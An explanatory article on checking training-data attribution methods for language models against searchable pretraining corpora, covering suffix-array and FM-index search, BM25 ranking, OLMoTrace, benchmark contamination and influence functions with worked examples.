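# Checking training-data attribution methods against searchable pretraining corpora

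## What does it mean to say that a model got something from its training data?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace what a language model writes back to the texts it learned from. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It learns to do this in pretraining, when its developers run it over an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages, called the pretraining corpus. They repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The parameters contain no list of the documents and no record of which document changed which number, so nobody can look up the source of an answer. Researchers can search the corpus for text that matches the answer, or they can use an attribution method, which scores documents by their estimated effect on the model's output.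 If the corpus is public, they can do both and compare the results.

Suppose a model completes the words "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with "Paris", and we want to know where it learned the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, an attribution method for questions of this kind. Chang and colleagues' 2025 slides on the method use the David prompt as their example, next to a web page that introduces him as a French painter born in Paris on August 30, 1748. The model may well have learned the answer from that page, but other pages also give his birthplace, and a model that knew nothing about David could still guess Paris because his name is French.

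### Containing, supporting and influencing

A training document can contain the words of the answer, meaning that a given string of tokens occurs in it. It can support the fact by stating or entailing that David was born in Paris. It can also have influenced the model, meaning that the model would give "Paris" a different probability if its developers had left the document out. These relations often occur together, but none guarantees another, as four invented documents show.

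| Invented document | Contains "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of Paris" | Supports the fact | Influence on the answer (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True or false: Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of Paris. Answers on page 9." | yes | no | none |
| "The man who painted *The Death of Marat* came into the world in the French capital." | no | yes | none |
| "Moreau, engraver, born in the city of Paris. Lefèvre, sculptor, born in the city of Paris." | no | no | makes "Paris" more probable |
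| "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of Paris." (the 300th copy of the same page) | yes | yes | none |

Anyone can fill in the two middle columns by reading the texts. The last column is assumed, because influence also depends on the model and on everything else in the corpus. The quiz line might actually have a lot of influence. Pretraining raises the probability of the next token whatever the surrounding sentence asserts, so a true-or-false question could teach the model "Paris" about as well as a biography does.

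Cases like the list of engravers and sculptors also occur in real data. When Chang and colleagues asked their model where a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died, it correctly answered "Addis Ababa". The passage that TrackStar scored highest doesn't support this answer. It is a biographical note on Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from statistical associations, for example between names and nationalities. A page about another Ethiopian named Alemayehu could plausibly strengthen such an association. But TrackStar's score only estimates influence, so this case doesn't prove that the page influenced the answer.

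Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding documents that entail a fact and distinguish it from "influence", whereas most of the literature uses "attribution" for finding influential documents. "Support" is a less confusing word for whether a text states a fact.

### Corpora that anyone can search

To check any of this against the text, a researcher needs the corpus itself. Chang and colleagues trained their models on the English part of C4, a public collection of web text in which they count 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Dolma, which Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues described in 2024, holds three trillion tokens. The largest effort of this sort is by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models and publishes their training data. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the pretraining corpus for the newest generation, Dolma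 3 Mix, which has 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply about three quarters of the tokens and academic PDFs most of the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, where one might first look for a painter's birthplace, make up 0.04%.

Even a corpus as open as this one does not exactly match the data the model was trained on. The published mix is a reconstruction of the data that Ettinger and colleagues sampled during training. They also stopped the run of their 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion tokens, so that model may not have been trained on every document in the mix. Pretraining was only the first stage. They then trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, which included synthetic question-and-answer text made from Wikipedia. A search for David's birthplace that covered only the pretraining mix would miss anything the model learned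 from the midtraining data.

Most models do not allow even this much. Heineman's (2026) Georgia Tech talk, *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, distinguished closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and fully open models, which also come with their data and training code. Most models labelled "open source" are open-weight models whose makers keep the datasets private, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including whether any third party has direct access to the training data. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before (on an older set of indicators), and training data was among the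 subjects on which the companies disclosed least. So the experiments that compare search with attribution mostly use C4, the OLMo corpora and a few other public collections. Outsiders cannot test whether their results carry over to the leading commercial models.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Influence has an exact definition, and it makes no reference to what a document says. Train the model on the full corpus and note the probability it gives to "Paris". Remove one document, train again from the beginning, and note the probability again. The influence of the document is the difference:

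influence of document z = P("Paris" | model trained on the full corpus) − P("Paris" | model trained on the corpus without z)

If the first probability is 0.62 and the second 0.60, the document contributed 0.02. A negative value would mean that the document had made "Paris" less likely. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison but keeps only the size of the change, not its sign. It also allows changing the document's weight instead of removing it.

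The definition is clear but almost useless as a procedure. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 H100 processors, and that the whole model would cost $2.75 million at market rates. Retraining the model once for each of the 3.87 billion documents, one run after another on the same machines, would take roughly half a billion years.

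Apart from the computation it requires, removing one document at a time can mislead. Suppose that exactly two pages in the corpus give David's birthplace and that either would have sufficed to teach it. If only one is removed, the model still answers "Paris" because of the other. Each page therefore has an influence of zero, although the model would not know the answer without the pair. Real corpora are full of such redundancy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that dozens of differently worded articles may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. One remedy, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) mentions, is to average a document's effect over all subsets of the training data. Each of the two pages then gets half the credit, because it adds everything when the other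 is absent and nothing when the other is present. This seems fairer, but the number of training runs it requires doubles with every document in the corpus.

The other problem is chance. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, warn that the effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining. Two runs on the same corpus will end with somewhat different parameters if they start from different random numbers or take the documents in a different order. Removing one page about David from among billions may well change the model's answer less than these differences do.

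Researchers can remove a whole group of documents and work with small models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models (GPT-2 is a small OpenAI model from 2019), one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without any example of a chosen fact or grammatical construction. Their largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth the size of Dolma 3 Mix. For models of ordinary size, researchers usually estimate the effect of removing documents with a method such as an influence function, which needs only the one trained model and the gradients and curvature of its training objective.

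### Why search looks like a good yardstick

If retraining cannot verify the estimates, exact search is the obvious alternative. It finds and counts every place in a corpus where a given string of tokens occurs, and tools such as infini-gram, WIMBD and OLMoTrace can do this for corpora of pretraining size. Ai2 (2025) advertises OLMoTrace as showing users which training documents contain text that matches an answer from Olmo. The result is complete for the indexed corpus, so a count of zero means that the string is not there. It is also reproducible, since two people who search the same index for the same string get the same list. Attribution scores are less reproducible, because they vary with the approximations used to compute them, and less complete, because they take so much computation that Anders and colleagues computed them for only 100,000 documents.

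Search is limited because it doesn't use the model. The same is true of BM25, a standard ranking formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Anders and colleagues use this to separate the two families of methods. Similarity measures use only the text, while influence measures try to estimate the effect of removing text and retraining the model. A search for David and Paris therefore returns the same pages for every model with the same corpus, whatever those models answer. Chang and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on C4 and tested them on prompts like the one about David. The smallest got 16.3% right, the middle one 28.0% and the largest 32.4%. All three had the same text available, so the corpus alone cannot explain why one model answers a prompt correctly and another does not.

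Search can therefore show that the model had the opportunity to learn David's birthplace from a certain page, but not that it did. If an attribution method ranks a page about French engravers first and the biographies of David far below, the method may have failed, or the model may really have relied on a general tendency to answer "Paris" for French artists. A match between the search results and the attribution ranking is also ambiguous. Sindlinger and colleagues note that a training example can score highly because it shares with the query some other feature that merely tends to occur together with the property of interest. A biography of David might rank first because of its French names and art vocabulary, with the sentence about his birth contributing little.

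Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, present attribution as a contribution to interpretability and safety, and *Concept Influence* (2026) defines it for any "behavior of interest" that can be expressed as a suitable mathematical function of the model's parameters. Attribution might let a developer whose model does something unwanted find and remove the documents responsible. If the method lists the wrong documents, the developer pays for another training run and the behaviour stays. Facts are a convenient first test of these methods because a reader can tell whether a document states the fact. Tracing facts can also reveal errors in a benchmark's answer key. Chang and colleagues traced answers that their benchmark had marked as wrong, including "actor" as the occupation of Ricky Gervais, where the benchmark expected "comedian".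 The first passage TrackStar returned correctly described him as an actor.

### How to score a ranked list

Search engines and attribution methods both return ranked lists of documents, so the experiments use measures from research on search. These measures all require a list of correct documents for each query. When the task is fact tracing, a document is "correct" if it supports the fact, so the measures alone don't show whether it influenced the model. For open-ended output, there is usually no list of correct documents. Anders and colleagues compare tracing ordinary answers to web search, where there is rarely an absolute standard for the right ranking.

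Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct document. Recall@k, as Chang and colleagues use the term, is the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top k. Precision@k is the share of the top k documents that are correct.

Suppose that a method returns its first supporting document at rank 1 for the David prompt, at rank 4 for a second prompt and at rank 20 for a third. Then

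MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 1.30 / 3 ≈ 0.43

and recall@10 is 2/3, since two of the three prompts have a supporting document among the first ten. MRR depends heavily on the very top of the list. If the David document slips from rank 1 to rank 2, the score drops to 0.27; if the third prompt's document slips from rank 20 to rank 200, it barely moves, to 0.42. Precision@10 does not follow from these ranks, except for the third prompt, where it is zero. If three of the ten highest-ranked documents for the David prompt give his birthplace, precision@10 for that prompt is 0.3.

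"Recall" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about a method. Yu and colleagues report recall@N, where N is the number of documents that teach a fact and recall is the fraction of those documents that the method ranks in its top N. If 50 pages give David's birthplace, and a method ranks one of them first and the other 49 below rank 50, then recall@10 for this query is 1 under the fact-tracing definition, while recall@N is 0.02.

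## What can exact search over a pretraining corpus establish, and what does it miss?

Reading through a corpus of trillions of tokens to count how often it contains "Jacques-Louis David was born in" takes too long to repeat for every question. Search tools therefore process the corpus once, in advance, and store the result as an index, a file in which a program can quickly look up where a string occurs. Types of index differ in speed and size, in what they treat as a match, and in whether a researcher can search for two names at once.

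### Sorting the corpus

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end of the corpus, so the six-word corpus "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes, starting at positions 0 to 5. Infini-gram sorts the suffixes alphabetically and stores only their starting positions.

| Place in the sorted list | Starting position | Suffix |
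|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | cat sat on the mat |
| 1 | 5 | mat |
| 2 | 3 | on the mat |
| 3 | 2 | sat on the mat |
| 4 | 0 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | 4 | the mat |

The suffix array is the middle column: 1, 5, 3, 2, 0, 4. Suffixes with the same opening words are always next to each other, so a program can count "the" by using binary search to find where its range begins and ends. It looks in the middle of the list, at place 3, and finds "sat on the mat". That comes before "the" in the alphabet, so the program rules out places 0 to 3. The suffixes at places 4 and 5, the last two in the list, both begin with "the", so the count is 2. The stored positions, 0 and 4, show where the word occurs in the corpus. A search for "the cat" narrows the range to place 4. "The dog" would belong between places 4 and 5, where there is no entry, so its count is zero.

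Each step halves the list, so searching a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. On RedPajama, a corpus of that size (an open reconstruction of the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model), Liu and colleagues measured 18 to 20 milliseconds per count for strings of 2 to 1,000 tokens. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for the pointer. Building the 10-terabyte RedPajama index took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counts from separate indexes can be added together. The indexes for RedPajama, Dolma, C4 and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code) cover five trillion tokens in total.

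Infini-gram also supports combined queries, such as a search for all documents that contain both "Jacques-Louis David" and "Paris". This matters for tracing facts because few pages will use the exact words of the researcher's prompt.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues turned their counts into a simple language model, which finds the longest ending of a prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts whatever follows it there. On human-written text, after they filtered out training documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts, the model predicted the actual next token 47% of the time. At the median position, the preceding six tokens occurred in the 360-billion-token index. A six-token match between a model's answer and the corpus is therefore no sign of copying, since matches of that length are common even in text a person has just written. Longer matches are more informative.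 When at least fifteen preceding tokens matched, the continuation in the corpus was correct more than three times in four.

This purely textual model was poor at predicting facts, such as the first token of a name, perhaps because the text it matches can leave out the subject of the prompt. If "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" does not occur in the corpus, the longest ending that does might be "was born in the city of". The model would then use counts of what follows that phrase in sentences about anyone's birthplace.

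### A smaller index

A suffix array is larger than the text it indexes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text with the FM-index, a structure common in bioinformatics. The index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. It replaces the text with a rearranged copy, which lists the symbol just before each suffix, with the suffixes in sorted order. For the toy corpus, with words as symbols, the copy reads "the, the, sat, cat, (start of text), on". To count "the mat", a program starts with the last word. "Mat" appears once in the sorted list, at place 1 (counting from 0), and the copy's entry at that place is "the", so the count is 1. Longer strings work the same way, one symbol at a time from right to left. The program can rebuild the original text from the compressed copy, so it doesn't need to keep the original.

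In 50 days, Xu and colleagues used one machine to index 45.6 terabytes of text, including three 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their index saves space but takes longer to search. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, counting a 1,000-character string takes 8 to 25 seconds on the two corpora for which the paper reports it, and showing a 3,000-character passage takes up to 4.5 seconds. Searching for documents that contain two strings becomes impractical, because the program would first have to work out the location of every match. The larger index is therefore still the better tool for a researcher who wants pages that mention both David and Paris.

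### Counting duplicates and test questions

A fast count can still mislead if we don't know what kinds of documents the corpus contains. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) examined ten large corpora with a toolkit called WIMBD. One part of the toolkit scans an entire corpus and tallies things such as document lengths, web domains and repeated texts. The other part uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that builds an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word. To find documents with both "David" and "Paris", the engine keeps those that appear on both words' lists.

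Two search tools can report different counts for the same string and both be correct, because they may define a match differently or count different units. Elasticsearch allows more freedom than a suffix array in defining a match. According to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), it processes text through configurable analyzers before storing it, and their output can range from normalized text to exact forms that keep the original formatting. If the analyzer lowercases everything, "Paris" and "paris" count as the same word, which they would not in infini-gram. WIMBD can report how many documents contain a string, while infini-gram's basic count is of occurrences, so a document that contains the string fifty times adds one to the first count and fifty to the second.

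Duplicates affect both kinds of count. Elazar and colleagues treated documents as duplicates if their texts were identical. In the Pile, 139 million of 211 million documents had at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus. These documents formed 64.6 million groups, and keeping one document from each group would remove about 74 million documents, a third of the corpus. About half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, and its most frequent text occurred 213,900 times. C4 had no exact duplicates because its makers had removed them, but it still had clusters of pages that a website had generated from a template, such as one page per telephone number.

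A raw count doesn't distinguish 300 copies of one page giving David's birthplace from 300 independent biographies. Whether to count the copies separately depends on the question. Each copy gave the model another chance to learn from the text, and the Pile repeats some sources by design, so every copy matters when estimating the model's exposure. When checking how widely the web reports the birthplace, the copies should count once because they are all one source.

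Corpora also contain questions from benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the test examples of 82 benchmarks. For 15 benchmarks, at least 5% of the examples appeared in at least one corpus, and RedPajama contained all of COPA, a test of causal reasoning. Xu and colleagues instead cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the corpus. By this measure, 1.4% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, were dirty in the Pile, compared with 32.6% in DCLM-baseline, a newer 17-terabyte web corpus.

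This matters for attribution because researchers often take their test facts from benchmarks. A search for such a fact may lead back to the benchmark rather than to an independent page about the subject. Some matching pages also contain the question without supporting its answer. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty questions. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without the correct answer. In a web crawl from January 2025, 30.2% appeared without it. Up to about 3% of the dirty questions in each corpus were coincidental matches. For example, the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a scrap of unrelated dialogue.

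A reader can only notice such cases by seeing the text around the match, which Elasticsearch can supply. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) used it to search the web corpus FineWeb for lists of problematic terms, and got back the number of hits and a highlighted snippet for each one.

### Ranking documents with BM25

A search for David and Paris may return thousands of pages, and someone has to decide which to read first. BM25 can put them in order. In the version that Anders and colleagues use, from the search library Lucene, the score is

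score(query, document) = sum over all words w of: q(w) × IDF(w) × f(w) / [f(w) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A)]

IDF(w) = log(1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5))

Here q(w) is the number of times the word occurs in the query, and f(w) is the number of times it occurs in the document. L is the length of the document, A is the average document length, N is the number of documents, and n(w) is the number of documents that contain the word. The user chooses the constants k₁ and b.

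Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. Suppose that in a corpus of one million pages, "Jacques-Louis" occurs on 50 pages, "Paris" on 50,000 and "the" on 990,000. Their weights are 9.9, 3.0 and 0.01, so "the" contributes almost nothing.

The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, it is 0.45 for a word that occurs once, 0.63 for two occurrences and 0.89 for ten, and it never exceeds 1. The part with b adjusts for length, because a long document contains many words by chance. With b = 0.75, a single occurrence in a document of twice the average length gives 0.32 instead of 0.45.

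For the query "Jacques-Louis Paris", an average-length biography that contains each word once scores 0.45 × (9.9 + 3.0), or about 5.9. A travel guide that mentions Paris ten times scores only 2.7. The biography correctly ranks above the guide, but a page that says Jacques-Louis David left Paris for Brussels also scores 5.9, because the BM25 score doesn't depend on word order or on what the sentence asserts. BM25 is still the usual baseline for fact tracing, and Anders and colleagues note that it often performs well there.

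### How OLMoTrace traces an answer

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) combines infini-gram and BM25 in a tool that takes a model's whole answer and shows training documents with matching wording. Its index for the chat model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct holds 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining, midtraining and post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant).

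OLMoTrace begins by finding the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. These spans must not begin or end in the middle of a word, run past a full stop or a line break, or lie inside a longer matching span. The team tested the tool on answers that averaged 458 tokens, and an answer of that length has more than 100,000 possible spans. Checking each span would be slow, but the sorted list of suffixes makes one search for each starting point enough. If the answer contains "the dog barked" and the corpus is again "the cat sat on the mat", the phrase would fall between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat" in the sorted list. The longest match can always be found in one of these two neighbours, so comparing the phrase with both shows that the longest match from this starting point is "the".

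Most of the resulting spans are uninteresting, so OLMoTrace keeps only one for every twenty tokens of the answer, or 23 for an average answer. For each span, it multiplies together the tokens' frequencies, as shares of all tokens in the training data, and it keeps the spans with the smallest products. Spans that are long or contain rare tokens tend to have small products. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus have a product of 10⁻⁸, while two that each make up a millionth have a product of 10⁻¹², so the shorter span ranks higher. When the team kept the longest spans instead, the retrieved documents were less relevant.

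For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if more than ten contain the span. It then merges overlapping spans and repeated documents, and ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. Word rarity is calculated over the retrieved documents only, so a word counts as rare if few of them contain it. In a test with 98 conversations, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds per answer on average.

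Liu and colleagues write that OLMoTrace retrieves all matches, whereas web search engines may drop some. The underlying index does this, but the interface shows the user only some of the matches. If a phrase occurs in 300 documents, the screen shows at most ten, and the document from which the model learned the phrase may well be among the other 290.

To evaluate the ranking, the team asked a human expert to rate the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same results averages of 1.73 and 1.28, and its ratings correlated well with the expert's (0.73 on a scale where 1 is an identical ordering). The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the settings, which raised its averages to 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top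 five. In the final version, 63% of the first documents and 55% of the top five were relevant, meaning a rating of 2 or 3, and the rest were too general or about something else. These final figures may be slightly too high because the team tuned the system on the same judge's ratings.

The ratings also measure only whether a document is on topic, not whether the model learned from it. Liu and colleagues warn in their limitations that users should not take the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. Elsewhere, though, they say influence functions require too much computation for trillions of tokens, and rely instead on the heuristic that documents with similar wording are likely to have influenced the answer. They didn't test this heuristic, although Anders and colleagues later compared BM25 with influence estimates on a far smaller scale.

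Some matches are only weak evidence that the model drew on the matching text. OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorized this step, or it may have learned the general formula from thousands of exercises. Both would produce the same text, because there are few ways to write that calculation. In a story in the style of Tolkien, the words "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase is so short and common that the match is very weak evidence that this document influenced the story.

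### When the words differ

Exact search is most conclusive when it finds no match. If the index holds everything a model was trained on, and a 30-token passage from the model's answer does not appear in it, the model did not copy that passage verbatim from any document. The corpus may still state the same fact in different words.

Most pages about David will word his birthplace differently. A search for "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of Paris" would probably miss even the page that Chang and colleagues showed next to their David prompt. BM25 would find that page through the shared names, but it would give a very low score to a page saying that the painter of *The Death of Marat* came into the world in the French capital, which shares only very common words with the prompt. Translation causes a similar problem. A French biography still contains "Jacques-Louis David" and "Paris",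 which BM25 can match, but a Russian one spells both names in Cyrillic and shares nothing with the English query. *SoftMatcha* (2025) presents a "soft" pattern matcher for corpora of billions of words, which also accepts wording close to the query. This helps with small variations, but someone has to decide how close the wording must be.

Exact search can miss a passage even when its words are identical to the query. Infini-gram searches for tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. Liu and colleagues therefore built a separate index of the Pile for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which use a different tokenizer from Llama-2. Even with one tokenizer, "Paris" after a space and "Paris" after a quotation mark may be different tokens, so a search for one can miss the other. Xu and colleagues avoid this by indexing the raw bytes of the text. Their search is still case-sensitive, and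 they warn that it may miss a test question because of a trivial difference in the text.

A corpus can also imply a fact that no single document states. Suppose one page says David was born in the same city as Voltaire, and another says Voltaire was born in Paris. Together they entail that David was born in Paris, but a search for documents containing both "David" and "Paris" returns neither page. This kind of search can also return documents that don't relate the two names. The longest document in the Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences, has 28 million tokens, so two names can easily occur in it a thousand pages apart and still count as a hit.

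Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much small changes to code can affect the search for its source in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They cut fragments from programs in a public code collection and asked several systems to find each fragment's source program among 100,000 candidates. To imitate a model that adapts code to a new context, they renamed some of the variables and functions. They gave every word of more than three characters that occurred more than twice in a fragment a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string.

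They compared OLMoTrace with their own system, HybridSourceTracker, which first uses a neural network to pick the 100 programs most similar to the fragment. It then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment, wherever those occur in the program. The scores are MRR in percent, so 100 would mean the right program always came first.

| Length of fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker | Difference |
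|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 | +15.6 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 | −3.6 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 | −29.7 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 | −45.3 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 | −42.0 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 98.2 | −39.1 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 | −32.0 |

OLMoTrace does better than HybridSourceTracker on the shortest fragments, about equally well at 15 tokens, and far worse from 30 tokens on. Gurioli and colleagues attribute this to the renaming. A seven-token fragment rarely contains a renamed word, so it usually matches in full. In a longer fragment, every renamed word breaks the match, leaving short pieces that many programs share. Changing one name affects HybridSourceTracker much less, because most of the short sequences it uses stay the same.

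The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The table labels OLMoTrace's fragments as renamed, while HybridSourceTracker's scores are identical to those from a run in which Gurioli and colleagues applied the renaming procedure only half of the time. This difference probably matters little, because HybridSourceTracker's average score fell by only four points when they raised the chance of replacing a word from 10% to 60%. The lack of OLMoTrace scores on unaltered fragments is a bigger gap. The original OLMoTrace doesn't let a match run past a line break or a full stop, and both are common in program code. A 60-token fragment covers between six and seven lines on average, so if Gurioli and colleagues kept this rule, OLMoTrace would have had to work with short pieces even without renaming. The test also used fragments cut from known programs, not code that a model had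 written, so it measures only how well each system finds the textual source of an altered passage.

### When the index is not the training data

All these searches assume that the index contains the text on which the model was trained, but often the two only roughly match. For their experiments, Liu and colleagues removed 1.3 million documents from the Pile before indexing it, because those documents overlapped too much with the texts they wanted to test predictions on. The removed documents made up only 0.6% of the total, but 5.3% of those from the code-hosting site GitHub. A search of this index could therefore return zero matches for code that a model saw in one of the removed files.

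Although OLMoTrace covers every stage of training, its index omits midtraining sources that were already in the pretraining data. A search can still find this text, but it undercounts pages used in both stages.

With most other models the mismatch is larger, and its extent is unknown. Elazar and colleagues list the models trained on each of their ten corpora and mark those whose training data differed from the indexed version or was never public. Six corpora have marked models, including the corpora paired with GPT-2, BLOOM, LLaMA and StarCoder. They list models trained on the indexed version for only three corpora: C4 (T5), the English part of C4's multilingual successor (umT5), and the Pile (GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia). A researcher who searches the Pile for a sentence that Pythia wrote is therefore searching the corpus Pythia was trained on. RedPajama is an imitation of LLaMA's training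 data, so a count of zero there for a sentence from LLaMA doesn't show that Meta's own data lacked it.

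## How do influence functions score a training document?

An influence function estimates how a trained model's answer would have changed if a given document had been missing from the training data. The estimate depends on the model, unlike a search for David's birthplace, which returns the same pages whichever model gave the answer. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to see how much a fitted model depends on single data points. Koh and Liang (2017) introduced them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

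### From gradients to a score

Influence functions usually work with the loss instead of the probability. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If removing a page lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.62 to 0.60, the loss on "Paris" rises from 0.478 to 0.511.

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian, written H, describes the curvature of the average training loss. It contains the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter changes, so a model with a million parameters has a million-by-million Hessian.

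Koh and Liang derive the formula like this:

1. Give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. With n documents, ε = −1/n removes z altogether.
2. Before the change, the model is at the minimum of the training loss, where the slopes from all the documents cancel out.
3. The extra weight adds ε × gradient(z) to the total slope, so the parameters must move until the slopes cancel again. A move of Δθ changes the total slope by H × Δθ. At the new minimum, H × Δθ + ε × gradient(z) = 0.
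4. The move is therefore Δθ = −ε × H⁻¹ × gradient(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. For a removal, this is (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient(z).
5. The loss on the query q changes by gradient(q) times Δθ.

Together these steps give

change in the loss on q after removing z ≈ (1/n) × gradient(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × gradient(z)

The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the query, so the document helped the model give that answer. Some papers put a minus sign before the score because they measure the effect of adding weight to the document.

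### A model with one parameter

As an example, we can fit the model y = θx to the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), with half the squared error as the loss. Since x is always 1, the prediction is θ, and the best fit is the average of the y values, θ = 2.

Now we remove the point (1, 3). Its gradient at the fitted value is θ − y = −1, and the curvature is 1. The formula gives Δθ = (1/3) × 1 × (−1) = −0.33, so it predicts θ = 1.67. Retraining on the two remaining points gives θ = 1.5.

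The formula predicts the right direction, but its predicted move of 1/3 is a third too small. It divides by the curvature of the original training set, and the removed point supplied a third of that curvature. With only two points left, the same pull moves θ by 1/2. For logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses an older formula that corrects for this by dividing by one minus the removed point's own share of the curvature. The same correction here gives (1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/2, which is the actual move.

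In a corpus of billions of documents, each document contributes so little that this error almost disappears. If the training set had 100 copies of each point, removing one copy of (1, 3) would change θ by −0.003344, and the formula would give −0.003333. But if all 100 copies were removed, the formula would again give θ = 1.67 when the true value is 1.5. This matters for corpora in which the same page occurs hundreds of times. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) note in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group of examples can shift the parameters so much that the estimate becomes inaccurate. They added further terms to the formula, which brought the estimates closer to the true values for linear models.

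The formula also approximates the step from the parameters to the query. Suppose the query asks how well the model predicts 3. At θ = 2 its loss is 0.5. The formula multiplies two gradients of −1 and predicts that removing (1, 3) will raise the loss by 0.33. The actual loss at θ = 1.5 is 1.125, a rise of 0.625. Part of the shortfall comes from the missing curvature correction. The rest comes from extending the slope at θ = 2 in a straight line, when the loss gets steeper as θ moves away from 3.

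### What the curvature does

With one parameter, the Hessian rescales all scores equally, but with more it can change the order of the documents. For example, a model might have two parameters, one that makes "Paris" more probable after any "born in the city of" and one that does so only for David. The table below uses invented numbers and omits the sign of the gradients, which is the same for all of them.

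| | General parameter | David parameter | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 9 | 0.5 | | |
| Gradient of the query (David, "Paris") | 3 | 1 | | |
| Gradient of a list of Paris-born engravers | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gradient of a biography of David | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |

Multiplying the gradients gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9 for the list and 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 for the biography. Dividing each product by its parameter's curvature before adding gives 9/9 = 1 for the list and 3/9 + 1/0.5 = 2.33 for the biography, which now ranks first. The general parameter has high curvature because thousands of other documents depend on it, and their losses would rise if it moved. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. Few documents mention David, so a single biography can move his parameter a long way.

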